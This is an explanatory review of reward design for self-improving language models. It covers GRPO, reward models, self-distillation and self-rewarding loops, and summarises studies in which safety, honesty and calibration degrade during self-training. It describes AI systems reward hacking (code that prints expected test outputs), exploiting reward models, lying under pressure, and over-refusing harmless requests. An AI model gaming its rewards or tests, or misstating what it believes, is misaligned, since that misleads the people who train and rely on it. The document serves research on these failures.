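# Reward design for self-improving language models: combining task performance, truthfulness and limits on harm

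## What a self-training loop optimises

In a self-training loop, a language model learns from its own output. The model writes answers to a set of problems, a scoring procedure rates them, and a training step makes high-scoring answers more likely. The changed model then writes the next batch. The loop can run for many rounds because people do not have to write or label the answers, but this also means that hardly anyone reads what the model learns from. The model gets better at whatever the score measures. If the score measures only success at tasks, truthfulness and safety can get worse while the score rises.

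The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a process that runs without continuing human annotation and in which each round builds on the last. The definition allows a compiler, a second model or a file of known answers to do the scoring, as long as nobody has to step in once the process is running. The survey distinguishes these loops from generating one batch of examples and training on it once. In a loop, the training data change as the model changes, and a mistake that the scoring misses is trained into the model that writes the next batch.

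The subject has become pressing because AI companies now hand a growing part of model development to models. Huamani and Ortutay of the Associated Press reported in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Los Angeles Times, September 2026) that Anthropic's model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development under human supervision. The share was below 1% in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But the company acknowledged in September, according to the Los Angeles Times report, that it had not yet worked out a safe route to full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors, or a way to keep such models aligned with human intentions.

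### One round of the loop

Suppose developers want a model to improve at mathematics. They sample several answers to each problem from the policy, which is the model seen as a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt. Because the sampling is random, some answers to a hard problem may be right and others wrong. The model cannot usefully train on these unlabelled answers until something scores how good each one is. This score is the reward, the number that training adjusts the model to increase.

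How a loop updates the model depends on the form of the reward. Some loops only filter the model's outputs. STaR, a method from 2022, has a model write out its reasoning, then trains it to imitate the reasoning that ends in the correct answer. Other loops rank answers in pairs and use a method such as direct preference optimisation to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Reinforcement learning uses a numerical score. Filtering acts as a reward even without a score in the update, because training makes whatever passes the filter more likely.

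Yang and colleagues review one theoretical account of how a model can improve by training on its own answers. On this account, the loop "sharpens" the policy by moving probability towards good answers that the model could already produce occasionally. This works only if the scoring identifies good answers more reliably than the model produces them. Their survey also reports a proof that the improvement is bounded by the fidelity of the verifier, the program or model that checks whether an answer is correct.

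### Where the score comes from

The most reliable scores come from outside the model. A program can compare a final answer with a known solution, run code against unit tests, or check a formal proof line by line. Even Absolute Zero, a system in which the model invents its own problems, uses this kind of check to score its solutions. Such checks exist mainly for mathematics, programming and other tasks with a definite right answer, and they cannot establish whether medical advice is sound or a summary is fair.

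For tasks like these, developers often train a reward model, a separate network that learns to predict which answers people (or some other judge) would prefer. It can score almost anything, but its scores are estimates, and training leads the policy to exploit errors by producing answers that the reward model scores too highly. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that reward models are highly sensitive to the random seed used to train them. Combining several reward models reduces this exploitation but does not eliminate it.

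A loop can also generate its own reward without outside feedback. In self-rewarding language models, the model grades its own answers and trains on the grades. Majority voting instead samples many answers to a question and rewards those that match the most common one. This assumes that different lines of reasoning tend to converge on the correct answer, so when the model is consistently wrong, the vote rewards the shared mistake. Self-grading has a related weakness, since language models tend to favour their own outputs when they act as judges.

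Self-distillation replaces the explicit score with extra context. The same model acts as a teacher, which is given the question and some helpful material, and as a student, which is given only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its word-by-word probabilities on that answer towards the teacher's. According to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), the helpful material may be a worked solution, a demonstration, feedback on the student's attempt or a reusable set of instructions.

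There is a reward hidden in this procedure, which Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, write out. For a question *x*, an answer *y*, a demonstration *c* and the current policy π_k, it is

$$r(y,x,c)=\log \pi(y\mid x,c)-\log \pi_k(y\mid x).$$

If seeing the demonstration makes an answer twice as likely, the answer earns log 2, or about 0.69; if it makes the answer half as likely, the answer loses the same amount. The approach assumes that the model with the demonstration behaves roughly as an ideally trained version would without it. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on a task in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to choose the right software tool for a user's request. The model solved 42% of the examples unaided and 100% with the appropriate demonstration. Since the demonstration showed how to handle the same request, the perfect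 score could reflect copying. To check, the researchers read 50 of the teacher's reasoning traces, and judged the reasoning valid in all of them. A false or harmful demonstration would make false or harmful answers more likely, so the hidden reward would favour them.

### From scores to an update

Many of the loops that use numerical scores rely on group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of *G* answers to the same question and measures each against the rest of the group. The result is the advantage:

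$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}.$$

Take four answers, two right and two wrong, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5 as well, and dividing gives +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one. (Some software divides by *G* − 1 when it computes the standard deviation, which shrinks the values to about ±0.87.) Training then raises the probability of the answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. A cap on how far the probabilities can usefully move in one update keeps the steps small. Other mixtures of right and wrong give other values:

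| Right answers out of four | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none to score |

Training strongly reinforces a lone correct answer in a group and strongly penalises a lone wrong one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that the model learns nothing from a group whose answers all score the same, even if all of them are wrong. A correctness reward therefore does not discourage falsehoods on questions the model always gets wrong.

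When another aim is added to the reward, the size of its reward matters only relative to whatever else varies within the group. If all four answers are wrong and two of them get a bonus of 0.1 for tidy formatting, the formula scales this difference to +1 and −1, the same values that correctness produced in the example above.

GRPO usually also includes a KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, often the model before training. The penalty is meant to stop the policy from drifting into strange answers that the reward overrates, but it penalises good changes as well as bad ones. *DeepSeekMath* gave the penalty a weight of 0.04 and sampled 64 answers per question. The paper's multi-round version replaces the reference model with the latest policy at the start of each round, so the penalty restrains drift within each round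 but does not limit the total. Some recent recipes, including *AgentMath* (2025), omit the penalty to encourage exploration.

### Task performance, truthfulness and harm

Task performance is the share of problems solved, tests passed or requests completed. It is the easiest of the three aims to measure, and most self-training loops start with it.

Truthfulness is harder to define because it covers several properties that can vary independently. Accuracy is agreement with the facts, while honesty is agreement between what a model states and what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and is made to get a listener to accept it as true. An honest model can therefore be wrong and an accurate one can lie. The definition also distinguishes lies from hallucinations, which are false statements presented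 as fact, whether or not the model believes otherwise.

Ren and colleagues tested honesty by giving models a reason to misstate a fact, such as a request to write misleading publicity. They then asked the same models neutral questions about that fact, took the consistent answer as the model's belief, and compared it with the earlier statement. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60), so a rising accuracy score is not reliable evidence of rising honesty. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the test catches only explicit falsehoods told under pressure, so the figures don't show how honest current systems are.

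A model abstains when it responds that it does not know the answer. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else discourages abstention, since a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 on average and abstaining earns 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) links this incentive to guess with high rates of hallucination. Always abstaining would be no better, because a model that never answers is useless even though it makes no errors.

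Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 of them are correct, its confidence is 20 points too high. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. The model can write down its confidence as a figure, or researchers can compute it from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words.

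A model's task score can rise while its calibration, one part of truthfulness, gets worse. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports training Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by GRPO with a reward for correct mathematics answers. Accuracy improved, but average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the calibration error in the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy grew from 0.312 to 0.362. The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from a single mathematics competition, AIME 2024, but Ma and colleagues also show why the effect is to be expected. A reward for correctness alone is highest when the model puts all its probability on a right answer. Nothing in that reward encourages the model to keep some doubt, and its certainty carries over to new questions, where the answer may be wrong.

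Harm includes harmful compliance, which is carrying out a harmful request, and harmful action, which became a separate concern once models could use tools. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) gives sending messages and purchasing items as examples of what such systems can do, and counts unauthorised actions and inserting malicious code among the harms. A scorer that is given only the model's final message would miss these harms, because the message can be unobjectionable even when the tool call is harmful.

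The opposite error is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.032). Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts on one benchmark and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of harmful ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% and gave unsafe answers to 29.71%. Those two results are consistent with a tradeoff, but Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both errors (0.80% and 0.16%), and Airavata, a model from India, had high rates of both (40.70% and 11.70%). The rates of harmful compliance are less certain than the rates of refusal, because the two judge models that labelled the answers disagreed more about what was unsafe. Still, a refusal rate on its own is a poor measure of safety, and a reward function that rewards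 only refusals would be a poor way to make a model safe.

### Reward, constraint or check

Every reward is a proxy for something its designers care about, and reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what it was meant to measure. Yang and colleagues use a closely related definition from Skalse and co-authors, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance by the true standard. They link it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. A program that recognises the unit tests and prints the expected outputs is reward hacking, since it passes without solving the problem. The overconfident Qwen model is a different case, because it did get better at mathematics while its confidence, which the reward left out, became less accurate. A better verifier would catch the program but would not fix the model's overconfidence.

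A developer who wants task performance, truthfulness and little harm from the same loop has to decide how to combine them. One option is to make the reward a weighted sum of scores for each aim, but then a large enough gain on the task can outweigh some harm. Another is to maximise task reward subject to a constraint, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers. Training often enforces the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises while the limit is exceeded and falls while it is met. If training does meet the limit, task gains cannot offset harm beyond it. Constraints also require more care in choosing what to measure, because a model can meet a limit on harmful answers by refusing everything and a limit on false statements by always abstaining. The reward or constraints therefore have to penalise over-refusal and needless abstention.

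The remaining option is to keep a measure out of training and use it only as a check. If an honesty test is held out, for instance, training does not reward the policy for gaming it, so a good result remains independent evidence. However, the test cannot improve the model. Developers can only use it to decide whether to stop, or to go back and change something else. The test also becomes less independent with repeated use, because developers who run fifty versions of a loop and keep the one with the best honesty score have begun to optimise that score, though more slowly than training would.

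## Before-and-after studies of models trained on their own output

The simplest way to find out how a self-training loop affects safety or truthfulness is to leave both out of the objective and test the model before and after training. If a safety score falls, that is a side effect, because the training did not target that score. Finding the cause takes further experiments, and existing studies differ considerably in how many they include.

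### Safety after self-play on coding problems

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest set of such tests. Their self-training tests focused on Absolute Zero, a system in which a single model writes programming problems and then solves them. The model proposes three kinds of task: predicting a program's output for a given input, finding an input that would produce a given output, and writing a program that fits a set of examples. A Python interpreter runs the code to check that each task is valid and, later, that the solution is correct. The model's reward for solving a task depends on correctness, and its reward for proposing one depends on how much it can learn from solving it, since it learns nothing from problems it always or never gets right. No person supplies a problem or a solution, and neither reward accounts for harm.

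Shao and colleagues compared four finished models published by Absolute Zero's developers with the Qwen2.5 models they started from. They sent both versions 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, 300 from HEx-PHI and more than 21,000 from SALAD-Bench. Another model judged each answer, and the safe rate is the share of answers that passed. On HEx-PHI, only the worst of five grades counted as a failure. The two models specialised for code also received 160 RedCode-Gen requests for malicious software, measured by how often the model refuses. The last column of the table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems.

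| Starting model | HarmBench, safe (%) | HEx-PHI, safe (%) | SALAD-Bench, safe (%) | RedCode-Gen, refused (%) | MATH500, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B Base | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – | 64.8 → 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Base | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – | 66.2 → 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 | 54.0 → 72.6 |
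| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 | 54.8 → 78.6 |

All fourteen safety figures fell while the mathematics scores rose by roughly 10 to 24 points. Some of the individual drops are small enough to be due to chance. HarmBench has 400 requests, so the difference between two rates near 60% has a standard error of about 3.4 points if the two sets of answers vary independently. A fall of 4.5 points there is weak evidence by itself. SALAD-Bench has more than fifty times as many requests, and the same calculation gives a standard error of under half a point, well below its smallest fall of 5.7 points.

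The collapse in RedCode-Gen refusals is the most dramatic result, but it needs careful interpretation. The judge counts an answer as a refusal only if it declines and contains no code, so even irrelevant code counts against the model. Absolute Zero trains a model only on programming tasks, so part of the fall may come from a habit of answering every request with a program.

The results show that self-play made harmful answers more common. They are weaker evidence that it removed a learned tendency to avoid harm, because it isn't clear that these models had much of one. All four are pretrained models, not the instruction-tuned versions, so they had received little of the training that usually teaches a model to refuse. Before self-play began, they already gave harmful answers to about a third of HarmBench requests. A pretrained model can also give a harmless answer by accident, because it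 misunderstands the request or drifts off topic, and it will do so less often as it becomes more competent.

Two other systems in the study started from models with more tuning. AgentGen has a model generate simulated environments and planning tasks, then trains on solutions to them. It started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and its safe rate on a set of 2,000 test cases for agents also fell. SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, trains on exercises that grow harder as it improves. Across 140 test cases, the rate at which it completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. But SEAgent also became much better at using software, and an agent that completes more tasks of every kind will complete more unsafe ones. Its success rate on tasks in one code editor rose from 13.0% to 40.5%. Greater skill does not explain why the agent stopped refusing some requests. For example, it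 declined to help make a video intended to frighten viewers on social media before training, but went ahead afterwards.

Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero for 200 training steps on the 7B Base and Coder models and measured the HarmBench safe rate every 10 steps to see when the decline happens. The smoothed curves slope downwards through the run, with no sudden drop. Because these were new runs, they also make it less likely that the decline in the published 7B models was due to chance.

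Looking for a cause, the researchers found that the problems and solutions the model had written for itself were ordinary coding material with nothing harmful in them. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train the original model to imitate the correct solutions from the 7B Coder run. Its safe rate fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, lower than the 63.5% measured after self-play. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that optimisation pressure is the root cause. The result also counts against blaming reinforcement learning or the self-play rewards in particular, since imitation did more damage without either. Earlier work by Qi and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, and Absolute Zero may be another example. The researchers did not train the model on a matching set of human-written problems, so it is unclear whether the self-generated data made any difference.

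Safety training afterwards recovered part of the loss. A round of preference training on 1,000 pairs of answers raised the 7B Base model's HarmBench rate from 59.5% to 62.75%, a gain of 13 answers on 400 requests. The original rate was 64.0%.

### Harmful compliance after self-distillation

Absolute Zero pushes the model hard towards writing correct code. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found a much larger loss of safety in a loop that hardly pushes the model towards any goal. The loop uses recursive self-distillation, in which only the teacher sees extra context and the updated student becomes the teacher for the next step.

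The training set contained 20 harmful requests, all of which the starting models, Phi-4 14B and Qwen3 14B, refused or answered safely. The extra context was a cue that stayed the same for every request and every step. The cues tested included "Excellent", "I like Owls" and, as a control, "Do not help with my request". In the off-policy version of the method, the teacher writes the answer given the cue, and the student learns to produce that answer without it. In the on-policy version, the student writes the answer and the teacher only supplies the target probabilities.

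Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the damage mainly on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe questions that were not in the training set. With "Excellent" and off-policy training, the share of questions on which the model complied rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3. The remark about owls raised Phi-4's compliance to 89%. On-policy training raised compliance less, to between 47% and 57% with "Excellent" and to 73% with the remark about owls on Qwen3. With the control cue, compliance stayed about the same or fell. The pattern was the same on a second benchmark, StrongREJECT, which scores how harmful each answer is.

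No term in the objective ever favoured harm. Self-distillation's hidden reward favours answers that the cue makes more likely, and the cue here, a one-word compliment, contains no request. However, the loop trains on whatever the current model writes. The first answers were safe, but once some became unsafe, the loop trained on those too.

For each setting, the headline figure comes from the checkpoint with the highest misalignment on held-out validation questions, after the researchers discarded any checkpoint at which more than 5% of answers had degenerated into gibberish or repetition. The off-policy "Excellent" figures come from the fourth and sixth passes through the 20 requests, which is only 80 to 120 updates. Models that trained for too long stopped producing usable text. A developer who picked a stopping point for some other reason would probably get a lower figure.

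Two controls suggest that recursion is the cause. In one, Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the original model as the teacher throughout. In the other, they fine-tuned the model directly on the same safe answers that the original teacher had written. Neither raised compliance. Simple arithmetic shows why replacing the teacher each round could matter. Suppose a cue raises the odds of a compliant answer by 10%, and each round makes the student fully match the teacher. With a fixed teacher, the odds rise by 10% only once. If each student becomes the next teacher, the odds rise by 10% every round, and after 100 rounds they have grown by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. A model that initially complied once in 1,000 times would then comply about 93% of the time.

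The mechanism can't be quite that simple, because when the researchers put "Excellent" into the original model's prompt, its compliance stayed the same or fell. The cue therefore had no visible harmful effect at the first step. The researchers hypothesize that it slightly shifts the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, and that recursion amplifies the shift. In support, they found that the trained model differed from the original mainly in those opening words, where earlier research also located most of the effect of safety training. They present the hypothesis as a starting point for further work, and it does not predict which cues are dangerous.

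Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested whether the effect depended on training with harmful requests. In early trials, random benign prompts did not cause it, although the paper gives no figures for them. The researchers therefore searched for benign prompts that would. They scored each candidate by estimating how much one self-distillation update on it would raise the model's preference for compliant answers over refusals on a separate set of harmful questions. They then trained on the highest-scoring prompts and repeated the selection as the model changed. The table gives compliance on SORRY-Bench after off-policy training with "Excellent".

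| Training prompts | Phi-4 14B (%) | Qwen3 14B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26 | 31 |
| 20 harmful | 94 | 97 |
| 5 harmful, 15 random benign | 90 | 72 |
| Benign only, highest-scoring | 70 | 83 |
| Benign only, lowest-scoring | 55 | 28 |

The selected prompts show that harmless questions, safe answers and a friendly cue can be enough to increase harmful compliance. They do not show that this is likely to happen by chance, because the search targeted harmful compliance. In the bottom row, Phi-4's compliance more than doubled on the benign prompts that the method rated as safest, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that random benign prompts have no effect. Either Phi-4 is more fragile than the early trials suggested or the scoring works badly for it.

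A more realistic version replaced the fixed cue with comments from a simulated user, played by a smaller Qwen3 model. This user was instructed to give positive feedback and accept refusals, and its first comments praised the model for refusing. Qwen3's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64%. Because the user had to be positive about everything, it would also praise unsafe answers, so its feedback no longer had a harmless effect once the model started giving them.

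In Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, larger models generally became more compliant: compliance fell slightly in the smallest model and rose by 64 points in the largest. Small models had less room to get worse because they complied more to begin with, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues also suggest that larger models respond more strongly to context, which is what self-distillation trains on. Scores on school mathematics and instruction following held up, so a developer tracking only those scores would have missed the problem.

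### Confidence over repeated rounds

There is less evidence on truthfulness, and most of it concerns calibration. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had two models answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and then criticise and revise their own answers over several rounds. Calibration error tended to rise from round to round. By the fifth round, the models' high-confidence answers were right less often than in the first.

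The models grew more overconfident, but in most of these experiments their weights never changed, so the overconfidence came from repeated self-revision, not self-training. Huang and colleagues also tested versions fine-tuned on another research group's dataset. Fine-tuning improved both accuracy and calibration for the weaker model, Llama-2-7B, but the stronger model was least accurate when fine-tuned. The paper is inconsistent about the remedy. Huang and colleagues recommend recalibrating after every round in the abstract, but in their results, recalibrating once at the end worked better.

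*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) studied an actual self-training loop. In each of five rounds, Qwen3-1.7B answered the same 3,000 trivia questions, then trained for two passes on those answers alone, with no filter to remove wrong ones. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 600 multiple-choice questions from another source and measured its confidence by the probability it gave each option.

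Accuracy barely changed, going from 57.3% to 56.7%. The model's ability to rank its answers, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, went from 0.711 to 0.704, a change within the noise. Confidence rose, but the starting model was already so overconfident, with an average confidence of 96%, that an increase could hardly show. Sumit and colleagues therefore corrected its confidence and applied the same correction to the later models. On the corrected scale, average confidence ended 4.9 points above accuracy.

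The correction they used divides the model's raw score for each option, *z*, by a single number *T*, the temperature, before turning the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

If two options have scores 2 points apart, the higher-scoring one gets a probability of 88% at a temperature of 1 and 73% at a temperature of 2. It is still the more likely option, so the model gives the same answers with the same accuracy. If self-training has made a model more confident in all its answers, a higher temperature can undo this.

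Fitting the temperature normally requires questions with known answers. Sumit and colleagues avoided this by choosing the temperature at which the model spread its probability over the options as widely, on average, as the calibrated starting model had. In all but one of the variants they tried, the resulting calibration error was within 0.010 of the error achieved with labelled data. After five rounds of the standard loop, the error was about 0.09 with or without the correction. The correction helped more in variants that had drifted further. When human reference answers replaced half of the model's own answers in each round, the model became badly underconfident, and the correction cut its error from 0.192 to 0.074. The method depends on accuracy staying the same. If a loop made the model more accurate, its confidence should rise too, and matching the old spread would keep that confidence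 too low.

Adjusting the temperature cannot in general repair a worse ranking of answers by confidence, and the ranking did get somewhat worse at the top. On the fifth of questions where the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. Someone who acted only on those answers would have faced an error rate about 50% higher than before.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* attributes a similar drift to the reward for correct answers, but this loop had no such reward, so the explanation must lie elsewhere. It is not self-training as such. If a model trains on exact samples from its own distribution, the average update is zero:

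$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\right]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

Training on an answer makes the model more likely to produce it again, but these effects cancel on average because the model produces each answer with exactly the probability it assigns to it. The standard loop broke this balance in two ways. It trained on each answer twice, which shifted the model towards the particular answers it had sampled. It also used top-p sampling, a common setting that drops the least likely words, so the training data left out the model's rarer choices.

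Sumit and colleagues removed these one at a time and tracked entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, on the answers it generated. The standard loop kept 79.5% of its entropy per round. Without top-p sampling it kept 85.6%, and with a single pass over the answers it kept 94.4%. With both changes, entropy stayed flat in the one run tested, but the model ended up somewhat underconfident on the multiple-choice questions. In another single run, training only on the half of the answers the model was most confident about increased its overconfidence, while training on a random half did not. Filtering by the model's own confidence is a common way to choose training data without labels, so a larger test would be useful.

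### Separating task gains from noise

Measured gains in task performance also need checking. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds on its own mathematics answers and ran the same evaluation on an untrained copy. Any improvement the untrained copy shows is an artefact, and its size is the null baseline that a trained model's improvement has to exceed.

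Many recent studies count which individual problems a model gains and loses, but a surprisingly large number of these changes can appear without any training. When Xu and colleagues counted them for an untrained model, using one answer per problem on 200 problems, it appeared to learn six and forget nine. They had set the model to always pick its most likely next word, which should give the same answer every time, but servers process requests in batches, and this can change the output. Sending the requests one by one cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

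Drawing many answers per problem helps, but one popular test of whether a model has learned something new remains unreliable. The test counts problems that the original model failed in all of, say, 128 attempts and the trained model solved at least once. An untrained copy of the original model passed it on 7 of 25 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. This happens because the model solves some problems only rarely. If it solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, it has a 53% chance of failing 128 times in a row and a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128, so the problem will look like a new ability about a quarter of the time. Requiring two successes reduced the untrained copy's pass rate to zero in the first comparison, but the rate averaged 5.8% over 110 such comparisons.

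Xu and colleagues replaced the cut-off with a statistical test for each problem. Every training run begins by evaluating the same untrained model, so a study with several runs already has repeated measurements of it. They pooled eleven of these evaluations, for a total of 1,408 attempts per problem, and tested whether the trained model's success rate was significantly higher than the untrained model's, adjusting for the number of problems tested. As a check, they held out each of the eleven evaluations in turn and tested it as if it came from a trained model. The test found no improvement in any of them.

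By this standard, self-training improved the model, but mostly on problems it could already solve fairly often. Of 22 AIME problems that the original model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts, the self-training methods improved results on zero to two, while training on answers from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, improved results on eight to eleven. Overall accuracy rose by 13 to 16 points with the larger model's answers and changed by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points in three runs of self-training on majority-vote answers. A variant that used the vote as a reward collapsed into repetition in all three of its runs. On the ten problems that the original model never solved, the difference between self-training and training on the larger model's answers was not significant, and three short rounds provide little evidence about what longer training could do.

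The audit also found losses that average accuracy hides. It examined STaR, which trains a model on its own correct solutions, using 1,163 problems chosen because the model might either solve or fail them. After training, the model lost 106 problems that it had solved before, although average accuracy rose by 5.6 points in the same run. This is far more than noise would explain, since an untrained model evaluated as many times typically appeared to lose eight. However, the count does not represent a normal rate of forgetting, because the researchers chose borderline problems.

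Small safety tests can mislead in the same way. In a trial with 10 harmful prompts, self-training appeared to cut refusals by 10 points, but the drop disappeared with 50 prompts. Three repeats of the larger test gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. Xu and colleagues conclude only that any real effect is smaller than about 11 points. The HarmBench declines of 4.5 to 7.8 points that Shao and colleagues found would be within that limit, so the two studies are consistent.

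### Before-and-after comparisons and cause

A before-and-after study with an untrained copy as a control can establish that training changed the model, but not which part of training caused the change. The model receives more updates, repeatedly sees one kind of prompt, learns from its own text, and is trained on a particular reward. Any of these could cause a loss of safety. To separate their effects, researchers have to run the loop again with one of them altered.

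Some of the studies tested what caused a change by removing or fixing the suspected factor. Freezing the teacher showed that the self-distillation result depended on updating the teacher during training. Removing repetition and truncated sampling showed that these accounted for the growing certainty on trivia questions. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that learn by storing notes on past tasks, with no change to their weights. Notes from harmless tasks raised GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behaviour on one benchmark from 37% to 51%. Extra instructions of the same length raised it only to 38%, so the longer prompt does not explain the increase.

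These studies do not show that the missing safeguard caused the deterioration. All the loops left safety and truthfulness out of the objective, but a model can also deteriorate with a safety term if the term is weak or measures the wrong thing. Only a comparison of two runs from the same starting model, identical except for the safeguard, can settle the question. The loops with the cleanest controls are also only somewhat similar to those that developers would want to use, since neither the trivia loop nor the self-distillation loop was designed to improve the model at anything. Absolute Zero was, and it succeeded, but it provides the weakest evidence about cause.

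## Experiments in which the model supplies its own reward

Researchers can isolate the effect of a reward by training the same model twice on the same problems, once with a reward based on the correct answers and once with a score the model supplies itself. Most such experiments use mathematics, where researchers can use an answer key to measure how often the self-supplied reward is wrong. The score usually comes from the model's grades for its own answers, agreement among those answers, or its confidence in them.

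### The model as judge

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of self-grading in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers and on 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. In each later round, a separate, fixed model wrote new prompts. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt and graded every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades formed a pair for direct preference optimisation. The first self-graded round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

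The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.94% before self-grading to 15.38% after one round and 20.44% after two. Its grades also came closer to human rankings. It did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, which Yuan and colleagues take as a sign that the training mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had. They expected the gains to level off eventually, but two rounds are too few to show when.

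The grading instructions award points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but none of the five points depends explicitly on whether the answer is true. The instructions call for web search where necessary, but the model could not search. A fluent answer containing a false claim could therefore score well. The final measure was GPT-4's preference, so the win rates don't show whether accuracy improved.

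### Agreement and confidence as rewards

A majority-vote reward replaces the judge with a count of the model's own answers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version in which the model answers each problem 64 times and a program extracts the final answers. The most common answer becomes the label. An answer earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise, and GRPO trains the model on 32 of the 64 samples. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions, without the correct answers.

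Training raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. A smaller model from the same family ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its own majority vote before training, which it could not have done just by learning to repeat that vote.

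Some of the gains on Qwen models may have little to do with voting. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes an experiment by Rulin Shao and colleagues in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. One disputed explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result in *TTRL*, a rise from 48.6% to 63.7% on the same test, is therefore better evidence than the Qwen gains that voting itself can help.

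Confidence rewards need only one answer at a time, because they use the probabilities that the model assigned to the words as it wrote them. The simplest multiplies these probabilities together. Another averages their logarithms:

$$r_{\text{prob}}=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad r_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Here *y* is the answer, |*y*| is its length in tokens (words or parts of words) and *y_t* is its *t*-th token. Other versions use the probabilities of every token the model could have written next, not just the one it wrote. Token-level entropy rewards a narrow spread of probability over these tokens, and self-certainty rewards a distribution far from uniform. All of these rewards assume that a model is usually more certain when it is right.

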